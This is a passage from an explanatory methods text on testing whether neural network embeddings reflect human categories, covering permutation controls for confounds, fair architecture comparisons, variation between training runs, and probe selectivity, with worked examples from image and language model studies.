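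The effect size also needs correcting, since R² is above 0 even when the labels are random. Manage and colleagues recommend subtracting the average R² under random labels, or the average over the shuffles the design allows. In the example with two batches, R² is 0.43. The average is 0.09 when labels are shuffled freely, so the category seems to account for an additional 34% of the variation. When labels are shuffled only within batches, the average is also 0.43, so the category accounts for no additional variation.

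A continuous nuisance variable, such as word frequency, needs to be cut into ranges before it can define blocks. Narrow ranges control it better but leave fewer possible shuffles. If the ranges are wide, some confounding remains, since the A words in a range may still be more common than the B words.

### When no shuffle can separate category from batch

Shuffling within batches works only if some batches contain more than one category. If batch 1 had contained only A items and batch 2 only B items, no shuffle within a batch would change anything, and p would be 1 whatever the embeddings looked like. That result wouldn't be evidence against grouping by category, because the test could not have detected it.

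Shuffling the category labels between whole batches can help if there are several batches per category. With three batches of A items and three of B items, there are 20 ways to assign the categories to the batches. Swapping the names A and B doesn't affect the score, so p can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10. With four batches of each, the minimum is 2/70 = 0.029. The number of items in each batch doesn't change these limits.

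Even this fails if the A batches differ systematically from the B batches. For example, if one laboratory supplied all the A batches and another supplied all the B batches, any difference between the categories could be a difference between the laboratories. The general requirement, called overlap, is that both categories must have some chance of occurring at every value of the nuisance variables. Manage and colleagues state it as a condition for interpreting their effect size causally. Without overlap, no permutation scheme or other analysis of the same embeddings can separate the effect of the category from that of the nuisance variable.

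Batch correction doesn't help if each category comes from its own laboratory, because subtracting each laboratory's average removes any real difference between the categories' averages along with the technical one.

The investigator then needs items whose category is unrelated to the confounding feature. A biologist can process cells from healthy and diseased donors in the same batch. With a language model this is often easy, because the investigator can write every item in every format before extracting the embeddings. Doing so would have exposed the bullet-point artefact in the depression study. If no such items exist, the investigator can report only that the embeddings separate the two groups, and cannot attribute the separation to the category.

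## Comparing architectures

Once the controls support a grouping, an investigator may want to know whether it depends on the network's architecture, meaning the layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. Networks with different architectures usually differ in other ways, and any of those differences can change how well the embeddings match the categories.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

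Both networks should train on the same data and for the same task. DINO and MAE share an architecture and a set of training photographs but train on different tasks, and one groups Clevr-4 images by shape while the other groups them by colour. If a DINO transformer were compared with a different architecture trained like MAE, the effect of the task would look like an effect of the architecture.

The test items, the clustering method and the rule for extracting embeddings should be the same for every architecture. The training settings can differ, because a learning rate that suits one architecture can make another train poorly. It is fairer to tune each network separately with the same effort, choosing settings by performance on the training task rather than by how well the embeddings match the withheld categories.

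The rule for choosing which layers to compare needs particular care because it can change the result. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) ran the Gemma-3-1B test described earlier on Llama-3.2-1B as well, using 40 sentences, half of them idioms such as "bite the bullet". A linear probe separated idioms from ordinary sentences best in layers 12 to 16 of Llama, with an accuracy of 0.975, and at the input layer of Gemma, with an accuracy of 0.85. Llama is therefore ahead by five sentences out of 40 when each model is tested at its best layer. The gap is far larger at the final layer, where Gemma's accuracy was close to chance. At the input layer, Gemma would probably do better, since Llama's early layers expressed the distinction only weakly.

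No single rule for choosing which layer to compare suits every purpose, but the investigator should choose one in advance and apply it to every network. If the rule is to use the best layer, a network with 80 layers has more chances of a high score by luck than one with 24. If the layers' scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of 24 would be about 0.039 above the average, and the highest of 80 about 0.049. The difference is small, and smaller still in practice because neighbouring layers are similar, but it always favours the deeper network.

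### Why one trained network is not enough

Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order, so training the same architecture twice gives two different networks. A claim about an architecture applies to the population of all networks that this training could produce. Each trained network, or run, is one observation from that population.

Testing more items does not replace training more networks. Suppose the scores of different runs vary around their architecture's average with a standard deviation of σ. With r runs of each architecture, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of

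σ·√(2/r),

even if the number of test items is unlimited. With σ = 0.03, this is 0.042 for one run of each, 0.024 for three and 0.013 for ten. A gap of 0.05 between two single networks could easily be luck, while the same gap between two sets of ten runs would be hard to dismiss.

A permutation test should therefore shuffle the architecture labels among runs. As with batches, the test needs at least four runs of each architecture to reach the 5% level. Running k-means from several random starts on one trained network's embeddings is useful, but it measures only the variation due to the clustering algorithm.

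### Recovering subclasses from networks trained on broader classes

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They used BREEDS, a set of hierarchies built from ImageNet's classes, which groups classes only if they share some visual features. One of its data sets, entity-13, has 13 superclasses, such as birds, furniture and garments. Nguyen and Kornblith kept four subclasses in each and trained the networks only on the superclass labels, so the 52 subclasses were withheld categories.

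After training, the researchers extracted embeddings of validation images, scaled them to unit length and clustered them with Ward linkage. They clustered the images of each superclass separately so that the superclass labels used in training would not inflate the score. As with the logical formulas, a clustering that separated only the 13 superclasses and split each into four at random would have an NMI of 0.65 with the 52 subclasses.

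The study compared three architectures, with three runs of each. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. ResNet-50 also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. All the networks trained on the same images, about 1,300 per subclass.

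The clusters matched the natural subclasses poorly. At the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, Ward linkage reached a purity of 0.368 on entity-13, and 0.364 and 0.377 on two similar data sets. Each subclass makes up a quarter of its superclass, but purity is higher than 0.25 even by chance. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, a superclass has 200 images, and shuffled labels would give a purity of about 0.31 for four clusters of equal size. The AMI was also low but above zero throughout the networks.

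The architectures differed in where the match was best. In VGG-16, AMI peaked at the first of three fully connected layers near the end. In ResNet-50, it tended to rise throughout the network and peaked at the end. To find out why, Nguyen and Kornblith added normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, to VGG-16. Batch normalisation uses statistics from a batch of images, while layer normalisation uses each image's own activations.

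Normalisation improved the clusters only in VGG-16's intermediate layers, and batch normalisation helped more than layer normalisation. Neither raised the highest AMI reached in any layer, but with batch normalisation that peak occurred earlier in the network. Someone who compared VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation at the same middle layer would conclude that batch normalisation helps a network represent subclasses, but would find no difference between their best layers. The researchers had no explanation for the shift.

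ViT-B had a lower peak AMI than ResNet-50. The paper describes this as a comparison with "similarly performing" ResNets, but the networks' accuracies on the superclasses they trained on were quite different:

| Network | Accuracy, natural superclasses | Accuracy, shuffled superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6% | 78.1% |
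| VGG-16 with layer normalisation | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ViT-B | 81.3% | 72.6% |

ViT-B formed worse clusters than ResNet-50 under these training conditions, but it was also 11 points less accurate on the natural superclasses. Its clusters may have been worse because it had learned its task less well, and transformers usually need more than entity-13's roughly 68,000 images to do well. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights. Testing whether transformers generally form worse clusters would require comparing the two architectures at equal accuracy, or with much more data.

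### Shuffling the hierarchy

For the right-hand column of the table, Nguyen and Kornblith kept the images but assigned the 52 subclasses to the 13 superclasses at random, so that a single label might cover a bird, a chair and two unrelated objects. The random labels were harder to learn, but the networks' embeddings matched the subclasses much better. AMI rose across the layers of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of all near the end. The same happened with living-17, a data set of 17 kinds of animal.

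The researchers propose that a network can recognise "bird" by features that all birds share, and then gains little from distinguishing kinds of birds. An arbitrary mixture has no such shared features, so the simplest solution is probably to learn separate features for each subclass and connect them all to the same label. This agrees with the principle from Saxe and colleagues' theory that a network learns the distinctions its target depends on, even though the target here never distinguishes the subclasses directly.

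Part of the improvement may come from the shuffled groups being easier to cluster. The clustering took place within each superclass, and it is easier to separate a bird from a chair than one bird from another, even with embeddings from a network that never saw the shuffled labels. A good control would be to use the networks trained on the natural hierarchy to cluster items within the shuffled groups. Any remaining advantage of the shuffled training would then be due to what the network learned. The gain was largest near the end of the networks, where the layers depend most on the labels, which suggests that some advantage would remain.

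Because the hierarchy affects scores for withheld subclasses, a network trained on natural classes and another trained on mixed ones would score differently for reasons unrelated to their architectures.

### Changing the objective

The loss function, which measures the network's errors during training, can also alter the clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 with squared error instead of the usual softmax cross-entropy. AMI hardly changed in most of the network but dropped in the last few layers. In a comparison of nine losses and regularisation methods, again with ResNet-50, squared error gave the worst clusters on four other image collections. Earlier work with the same trained networks had found that plain softmax gave the best features for linear classifiers, but some of the alternatives gave better clusters, especially on photographs of cat and dog breeds. Ranking networks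 by linear classifier performance is therefore a poor guide to how they would rank by clustering.

Training ResNet-50 on subclass labels instead of superclass labels usually made its embeddings cluster the other collections only slightly better. The exception was the cat and dog breeds, which overlapped directly with the training subclasses.

Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, isolated the training objective more cleanly. They trained two versions of a ResNet-18 encoder on the same CIFAR-100 photographs, with the same kinds of alterations, such as cropping and changes of colour. One version learned to name the object, while the other learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

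The researchers then tested object categories that were absent from training. They averaged the embeddings of ten examples per category, assigned other images to the nearer of two averages, and recorded the error rate for each pair of categories. They clustered the categories by these error rates and compared the clusters with human groupings, such as large carnivores. They conclude that the network trained without labels agreed well with human categories. Because both versions used the same encoder, its architecture can't explain a difference between them.

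### Equal scores, different clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith found that different runs of the same architecture had almost identical curves of AMI by layer but had learned different groupings. The agreement between the clusters from different runs, measured with the ARI, was surprisingly low at most layers. Ward linkage has no random start, so the disagreement came from the training.

A small example shows how this is possible. Category A contains the items A₁ to A₄, and category B contains B₁ to B₄. Two runs produce these clusters:

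| Run | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁ | A₄, B₂, B₃, B₄ |
| 2 | A₁, A₂, A₄, B₂ | A₃, B₁, B₃, B₄ |

In each run, both clusters have three items of one category and one of the other, so the runs recover the categories equally well, with an ARI of 0.125. But they misplace different items. Each cluster of run 1 shares only two of its four items with each cluster of run 2, so the ARI between the runs is −0.17, which is worse than chance.

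Two clusterings can both match the categories and still differ substantially from each other only when their match with the categories is weak, because two clusterings that match the categories almost perfectly must also match each other. The results for the networks trained on the shuffled hierarchy support this, since their last layers had both a higher AMI and much higher agreement between runs.

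Runs can agree with each other even when their clusters don't reflect the categories. In VGG-16 trained on the natural hierarchy, the runs agreed most at the first convolutional layer, where the embeddings are still close to the raw pixels. Two networks can agree there just because they received the same photographs.

A single run therefore supports a claim about the average match ("this architecture recovers some of the subclasses") much better than a claim about particular items ("this architecture groups these two boats together"). Testing a claim about particular items requires counting how often they share a cluster across many runs. Comparing two architectures also requires a baseline for how well runs of the same architecture agree. If two runs of VGG-16 have an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only 0.1 with each other, an ARI of 0.1 between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 is not evidence that their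 designs lead to different groupings.

### Supervised and self-supervised networks on unseen images

Lowe and colleagues compared architectures and training methods on a wider range of categories. Their 26 image collections run from everyday objects to tumour tissue, and all the networks had trained only on ImageNet. Some had learned its labels. The others were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from the photographs alone. The researchers used ResNet-50 and ViT-B versions of several methods and averaged the AMI over six clustering procedures. Six of the collections illustrate the pattern, with AMI in per cent:

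| Collection | ResNet-50, labels | ResNet-50, DINO | ViT-B, labels | ViT-B, DINO | ViT-B, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 57 | 43 | 76 | 66 | 29 |
| Car models | 22 | 13 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| Flower species | 62 | 78 | 67 | 88 | 54 |
| Tumour tissue | 26 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Satellite images | 66 | 74 | 61 | 74 | 52 |
| Handwritten digits | 71 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 56 |

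Networks trained on labels did better with everyday objects and cars, while DINO did better with flowers, tumour tissue and satellite images. This held for both architectures in every row except the last, where the differences are tiny. Across all 26 collections, networks trained on labels tended to do better on images similar to ImageNet, and self-supervised networks tended to do better on images very different from it. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, because each group contained only three to eight collections and results varied widely within a group.

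The training method often made more difference than the architecture. Among networks trained on labels, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B changed the score by five points or less in five of the six rows. Switching ViT-B's training from DINO to MAE lowered the score by 7 to 37 points. On the handwritten digits, MAE scored 56%, barely above the 54% from clustering the raw pixels.

Further training on ImageNet's labels made the self-supervised networks' results more like those of the supervised networks. For the ResNet-50 trained with DINO, AMI rose from 43 to 57% on everyday objects but fell from 43 to 22% on tumour tissue. For MAE, AMI on everyday objects rose from 29 to 73%. The architecture stayed the same in these comparisons, so the change must come from the additional training.

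The effect of architecture also depended on the training method. On photographs of 555 types of North American birds, ResNet-50 scored 40% and ViT-B scored 38% when trained on labels, but 21% and 44% when trained with DINO. Lowe and colleagues suggest that DINO trains a transformer to focus on the main object, which a ResNet can't do in the same way because it has no attention mechanism.

They tested this by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. The transformer trained with DINO scored 73% when the background came from a photograph of the same category and 61% when it came from a random one. The ResNet trained with DINO fell from 59% to 43%, and a transformer trained with another self-supervised method, MoCo-v3, fell from 65% to 44%. The smaller drop for the DINO transformer fits their explanation, which requires both the transformer and DINO.

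The researchers do not judge which architecture generalises better, because ViT-B is a much larger network than ResNet-50. Their caution is justified, especially since they had only one trained network for each combination.

Lowe and colleagues found a strong correlation between the silhouette and AMI, especially after UMAP, but it combines differences between networks with differences between collections, which limits its use for choosing an architecture. Some collections are easy for almost every network. Satellite images would score high on both measures and faces low on both, even if the silhouette could not tell a good network from a bad one on the same images. The correlation within each collection is a better guide to whether the silhouette can be used to choose a network. Lowe and colleagues also warn that the relation may not hold for partly trained networks, because untrained ones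 behaved differently in their tests.

### Human categories in language models

Large language models cost so much to train that researchers rarely do several runs. They usually compare finished models that differ in data, size and objective as well as architecture. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 such models on 1,049 items from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The items belong to 34 categories, such as birds and furniture.

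The researchers extracted static embeddings from each model's input table and contextual embeddings from its hidden layers after it had read each word in the sentence "This is a [word]." If a word consisted of several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They then ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories. For the contextual embeddings, they reported results from each model's best layer.

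Shani and colleagues report a mean AMI of about 0.45 for the static embeddings and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models 100 times its size.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used the same human categories and sentence to test eight models from the Gemma, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral families. The models' static embeddings had AMIs between 0.06 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.10. At the best layer, the AMIs were between 0.30 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.41. The two studies' results are fairly close for the hidden layers but very different for the static embeddings.

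Three differences in method could have contributed:

- **The models.** All eight in the later study are decoders, which predict the next token from the ones before it. The earlier study also had encoders such as BERT, and older word embeddings. But only about eight of its models were not decoders. Even if all of those had scored 0.60 and the decoders 0.10, the mean would have been about 0.2.
- **The clustering algorithm.** Bolik and colleagues used k-medoids with cosine distance. It works like k-means, but the centre of each cluster has to be one of the items. This could lower the scores, yet it did not keep the hidden layers from scoring well.
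- **The formula for AMI.** Bolik and colleagues normalised by the larger of the two entropies, and AMI more often uses their average. The average is at least half the larger one, so this can change the score by a factor of roughly two at the very most, and by much less when the clusters are of similar size. A factor of more than four separates 0.10 from 0.45.

The best explanation is in the appendix to the earlier paper, which lists static AMIs for each model on each of the three sets of items. The highest is 0.29, so no average of these numbers can be 0.45, although the appendix describes them as the detailed version of the results in the main text. BERT-large has 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16, and nearly all the decoders are below 0.15. The decoders' values are similar to those of Bolik and colleagues, who describe their own result as consistent with the earlier study.

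The exact values in the appendix are also unreliable. Some NMIs are negative, which is impossible, and many AMIs are higher than the corresponding NMI, which is impossible if both use the same normalisation. But a separate calculation also came out near 0.1, so that is the more credible figure for the input tables of decoders.

Because the rise is from 0.45 to 0.55, Shani and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers enhance a grouping already present in the input table. If the rise is instead from 0.10 to 0.41, most of the grouping in these models appears only in the hidden layers.

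In the later study, Bolik and colleagues mainly examined the features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states. They tested whether words in the same category activate the same features. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either. Clusters based on this similarity usually matched the human categories slightly less well than clusters based on the hidden states themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the best AMI was 0.30 with features and 0.43 with hidden states.

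Six autoencoders for the same model, Gemma 3 27B, gave peak AMIs from 0.27 to 0.44. That range is nearly as wide as the range across the eight language models, so changing how embeddings are extracted can matter as much as changing the model.

### Whether encoders beat decoders

Shani and colleagues also conclude that encoders match human categories better than decoders do, and suggest that understanding and generating language may need different architectures. An encoder such as BERT represents each token using the words on both sides of it, and learns by filling in hidden words.

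Size can't explain BERT's result, because BERT is smaller than nearly all the decoders. Larger models did not score systematically higher in English, but they did when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. This is probably because the smaller models had seen too little text in those languages. The finding that architecture matters more than size therefore applies to English.

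The choice of layer does not explain it either, because picking the best layer slightly favours deep models, and the large decoders are deeper than BERT. It does affect a related result, from Shani and colleagues' test of whether the embeddings of typical members, such as a robin, are closer to the category's name than those of less typical ones, such as a penguin. With static embeddings, BERT-large's correlations with human ratings were 0.25 to 0.38 on the three sets of items, well above those of most decoders. At the layer that best separated the categories, they were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, no better than those of many decoders.

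The extraction rule may put decoders at a disadvantage. If a model splits "penguin" into "pen" and "guin", a decoder computes its state for "pen" before it processes "guin", so the average of the two states includes one that doesn't reflect the whole word. In an encoder, both states can reflect the whole word. Shani and colleagues tried several ways of combining tokens and found that averaging gave the most consistent results, but averaging could still favour one architecture. Testing only words that are a single token in every model would remove the problem.

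The training objective is the most serious difficulty in comparing architectures. The models that did well include BERT and its relatives, CLIP's text encoders, and the older word embeddings word2vec and GloVe. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer in which each token draws only on earlier ones, as in a decoder, but it learned to match captions with images. Word2vec and GloVe have no attention at all. These models share no architectural feature that the decoders lack, but none of them learned by predicting the next token from all the preceding ones, so their objectives may explain why they did well.

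The researchers tried to reduce the influence of training data by comparing GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5 models, and encoders again did better. But only T5 has an encoder, so the result rests on one model family. T5 also learned from different text than Pythia did, and it learned by filling in missing passages.

The encoders are not consistently better either. In the appendix, the static embeddings of DeBERTa-large have AMIs of 0.04, 0.29 and 0.06 on the three sets of items, while those of Gemma 2 9B, a decoder, have 0.13, 0.16 and 0.14. The decoders are also far from independent, since thirteen are versions of Qwen and several others started from Qwen's weights. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Changing the random starts of k-means hardly affected the scores, but this doesn't measure how much a second training run of BERT would differ from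 the first.

The evidence supports only the specific observation that a small encoder from 2018 matched human categories at least as well as much larger decoders. Testing the general claim about architectures would require training encoders and decoders of the same size on the same text, several times each. A third group, with a decoder's left-to-right attention but a different training objective, would help separate the effect of attention from that of the objective.

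A comparison of architectures would also need to use models with similar amounts of training. Shani and colleagues followed one decoder, OLMo-7B, through 57 saved versions. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. Over the rest of training, the best layer moved from around layer 29 to layer 23. Two models with the same architecture could therefore appear to organise categories at different depths just because one had trained for longer.

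### What agreement between architectures adds

If several architectures group the items in the same way, the grouping is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. It could still come from shared training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and most of the image networks in this section learned from ImageNet.

Two architectures can agree because both have learned a regularity other than the category the investigator has in mind. Lowe and colleagues also clustered photographs after covering the object with a texture from the background. With networks trained on labels, the AMI between the clusters and the covered objects' categories was 26% for ResNet-50 and 27% for ViT-B. Neither network could have recognised the object, but their scores were nearly the same because both had learned which backgrounds tend to accompany which objects.

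For the same reason, the similar scores of the seven language models in Iyer and colleagues' study of emotions are not seven independent confirmations. When models share most of their training data, testing another architecture gives little evidence about whether the grouping would appear with different data.

Comparing clusterings between pairs of runs can help to separate the possible causes:

| What the two runs share | What their agreement measures |
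|---|---|
| Architecture and training data | The highest agreement to expect, given the randomness of training |
| Training data only | How far the grouping depends on the architecture |
| Architecture only | How far the grouping depends on the training data |
| Neither | How well the grouping survives a change of both |

Suppose the average ARI is 0.40 in the first row, 0.38 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Changing the architecture then barely reduces the agreement, while changing the data removes most of it. This suggests that most of the shared grouping comes from the data, even if many architectures produce it.

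The different data must come from a different source, because two halves of ImageNet would share no images but would still show the same objects against the same kinds of background. Computing the agreement for the raw inputs and for untrained networks is also useful, since all the runs cluster the same test items and may agree for that reason alone.

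## Interpreting a match or a failure to match

Clustering, a two-sample test and a linear probe can give different answers about the same embeddings. Assuming the controls have ruled out simpler explanations, these are the usual combinations:

| Clusters match | Distributions differ | Linear probe succeeds | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The category is one of the main divisions among the embeddings |
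| Yes | Yes | No | The categories form separate groups, but no flat boundary divides them, as in the ring example |
| No | Yes | Yes | The embeddings contain the category, but larger differences determine the clusters |
| No | Yes | No | The categories differ in some other way, such as spread, or the difference is significant but trivial |
| No | No | No | This layer shows no sign of the category, or there are too few items to detect it |

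A match or a successful probe always implies a difference in distribution. If the two-sample test finds none, it may have had too little power or been unable to detect this kind of difference. Alternatively, the labels may have leaked into the clustering or the probe.

Success is a matter of degree, especially for the probe. If the two categories in the ring example are the same size, a line just beside the centre cuts the ring in half but still sorts 75% of the items correctly. The investigator should therefore decide beforehand what accuracy counts as success.

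### Seven language models and 28 emotions

In the study of emotions by Iyer and colleagues, the clusters matched the 28 labels poorly, with an AMI of about 0.2 at best, but linear probes predicted the labels fairly well. To find out which grouping the embeddings did support, the researchers ran k-means on each model's best layer with every number of clusters from 2 to 35.

The silhouette score was highest at two clusters in all seven models. One cluster contained mostly positive comments and the other mostly negative ones. Treating the clusters as predictions of positive or negative feeling gave a balanced accuracy of 0.78 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit neatly into either cluster.

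The data set, GoEmotions, also comes with two coarser sets of labels. One sorts the emotions into six families plus "neutral", and the other into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. The researchers counted how many clusters each set needed to reach 95% of its own highest AMI, and trained probes on all three:

| Labels | Clusters needed | Probe, macro F1 | Macro F1 of always answering "neutral" |
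|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 13–17 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.02 |
| 7 families | 3–6 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.07 |
| 4 sentiments | 2–4 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.13 |

The probe scores rise partly because choosing among four labels is easier than choosing among 28. But even the scores for individual emotions are far above the trivial baseline.

The clusters also contain some information about individual emotions. The probability that two comments shared a cluster was 0.14 to 0.18 if they had the same emotion label, 0.05 to 0.06 if they had different emotions from the same family, and about 0.03 if their emotions came from different families. The ratio of the last two probabilities is the 1.7 to 2.2 reported earlier. In every model, fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs of emotions, out of 378 possible pairs, that shared clusters most often.

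These results depend on the method. In the smallest Llama model, the highest AMI fell from 0.171 to 0.106 when the prompt did not ask for the emotion. The family effect was also less consistent under agglomerative clustering and cosine distance.

### How a label can be readable without forming a cluster

Suppose a network places eight comments in a two-dimensional space:

| Emotion | Embeddings |
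|---|---|
| Fear | (−7, 1) and (−5, 1) |
| Nervousness | (−7, 0) and (−5, 0) |
| Joy | (5, 1) and (7, 1) |
| Pride | (5, 0) and (7, 0) |

K-means with two clusters separates the negative emotions from the positive ones, with a mean silhouette of 0.85. With four clusters, it groups comments that have the same first coordinate, such as (−7, 1) and (−7, 0), so every cluster contains two different emotions. The AMI with the four emotions is −0.17, slightly worse than chance, and the mean silhouette drops to 0.53.

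K-means prefers this grouping because it is more compact. The total squared distance to the cluster centres is 2, compared with 8 for the four emotions. A linear probe can nevertheless sort all eight comments correctly. For a comment at (x, y), it can use these scores:

- fear: −x + y − 0.5
- nervousness: −x − y + 0.5
- joy: x + y − 0.5
- pride: x − y + 0.5

The comment at (−5, 0), for example, scores 4.5 for fear, 5.5 for nervousness, −5.5 for joy and −4.5 for pride. The second coordinate accounts for less than 1% of the variation among the embeddings but all of the difference between fear and nervousness. Clustering groups embeddings by their large differences, whereas a probe can weight a small difference heavily enough to distinguish the two emotions.

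The emotion embeddings probably have this kind of structure in more dimensions. Iyer and colleagues found that the averages of the 28 emotions spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, so the embeddings contain much more than the split between positive and negative.

A network can depend on a category that forms no visible cluster. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. The easy question's answer was a linear function of the input, and the hard question's answer was a complicated nonlinear function. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variation and the hard one for only about 5%. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost no trace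 of the hard one.

This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variation. Training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. An investigator who used the hard answer as the withheld category would find no match, even though the network computes that answer and its output depends on it.

### Clusters that follow something else

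Conversely, clusters can look convincing but follow something other than the category. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to remove noise from 1.2 million small ImageNet photographs, without giving it the object classes. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the network's middle block over the whole image to get one embedding per photograph, then ran k-means on the embeddings.

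The clusters followed the general layout of the scene more than the type of object. One contained athletes and dogs on grass, and another various sea creatures against a blue background. The clusters grouped dogs by pose instead of breed, and cars by the direction they faced.

For 100 random pairs of clusters, the researchers compared the distance between the centres with the spread of the items along the line joining them. The centres were always more than two standard deviations apart, while pairs of object classes overlapped much more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because k-means produces such separation even where there are no gaps. If it splits points spread evenly along a line into two halves, their centres are 3.5 standard deviations apart. For a single bell-shaped distribution, the figure is 2.6.

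The researchers got better evidence by also starting k-means from the average embedding of each object class, which gave the classes the best possible chance of being recovered. The algorithm still moved images between clusters until the groups again followed scene layout. The classes are therefore not even a locally optimal way to divide these embeddings into compact clusters.

The embeddings may still contain information about object classes. Earlier studies had used the internal activations of such networks to classify images with considerable success, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out. They compared their own groups with the classes by looking at the images and the separation of the groups, not by computing a score such as the AMI, so their comparison does not precisely measure the partial match.

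### A failure of the network or the wrong taxonomy

When clusters don't match the categories, the network may have failed to learn a real distinction, or the human taxonomy may have been the wrong standard to judge it by.

For the denoiser, the second explanation is more convincing. Removing noise from a photograph of a dog requires information about outlines, textures and overall layout, and knowing the exact breed helps little. *Clustering* (2022), an introduction to clustering methods, similarly argues that an algorithm's failure to meet a criterion means very little if the algorithm was never intended to meet it.

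The emotion labels are open to the same objection. GoEmotions reports that people's own ratings also grouped the emotions into broader sentiments. The annotators agreed relatively little about which comments expressed nervousness, so the overlap between nervousness and fear may come from the labels or the comments themselves. Reddit comments are often short, and people would probably disagree about many of them.

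But the taxonomy isn't arbitrary, because its creators removed emotions that annotators found hard to tell apart and found that the remaining 27 were distinguishable in human ratings. The prompt also asked the models to name the emotion, so the distinctions were relevant to the task. The models still named the emotions poorly, with a macro F1 of only 0.06 to 0.29 even with the full list of labels in the prompt.

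Both explanations therefore seem partly right for the emotions. The probes show that the models kept the finer distinctions, but these affect the embeddings much less than whether an emotion is positive or negative.

Blaming the taxonomy can explain away any negative result, so that explanation needs independent support. One check is to score two people's labels for the same comments against each other. If their AMI were 0.25, a model's score of 0.21 would be close to the best one could expect. If it were 0.70, the model would be missing something that people recognise. Iyer and colleagues could not compare the clusters with disagreements between annotators because they used only one combined label per comment.

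The same items can have several valid groupings, as in Clevr-4, so another check is to name the alternative taxonomy and test it on new items.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from category labels, so its success may reflect that training rather than how the network arranged the items. For example, if an embedding identifies each word uniquely but doesn't encode whether it is a noun or a verb, a flexible enough probe could still memorise the class of every word. Testing the probe on new sentences would not reveal this if they contained the same words as the training sentences.

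Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure such memorisation. They trained probes to predict 45 parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. Grammar can't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

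| Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved its score largely by memorising words. The linear probe is the most selective, though it also memorised a good deal.

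Measuring selectivity can change the conclusion drawn from an untrained control. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that processed the same word embeddings. Accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network and more on learned properties in ELMo.

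The control task works only if items recur. In a test on chemical elements, each element has one embedding, so a probe can't predict the random labels of elements it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on the control task would be at chance, so selectivity would add nothing to a comparison with chance. The emotion study has a similar limitation because most comments occur only once. Individual words do recur, however, and a word such as "thanks" may reveal the label by itself. Training the same probe on word counts would show how much of its score came from such words.

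*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped clearly when the embeddings came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the probe, so low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

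The control can also target a specific nuisance variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish successful from failed cases, using hidden states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes outscored the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

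### Information that is present but not used

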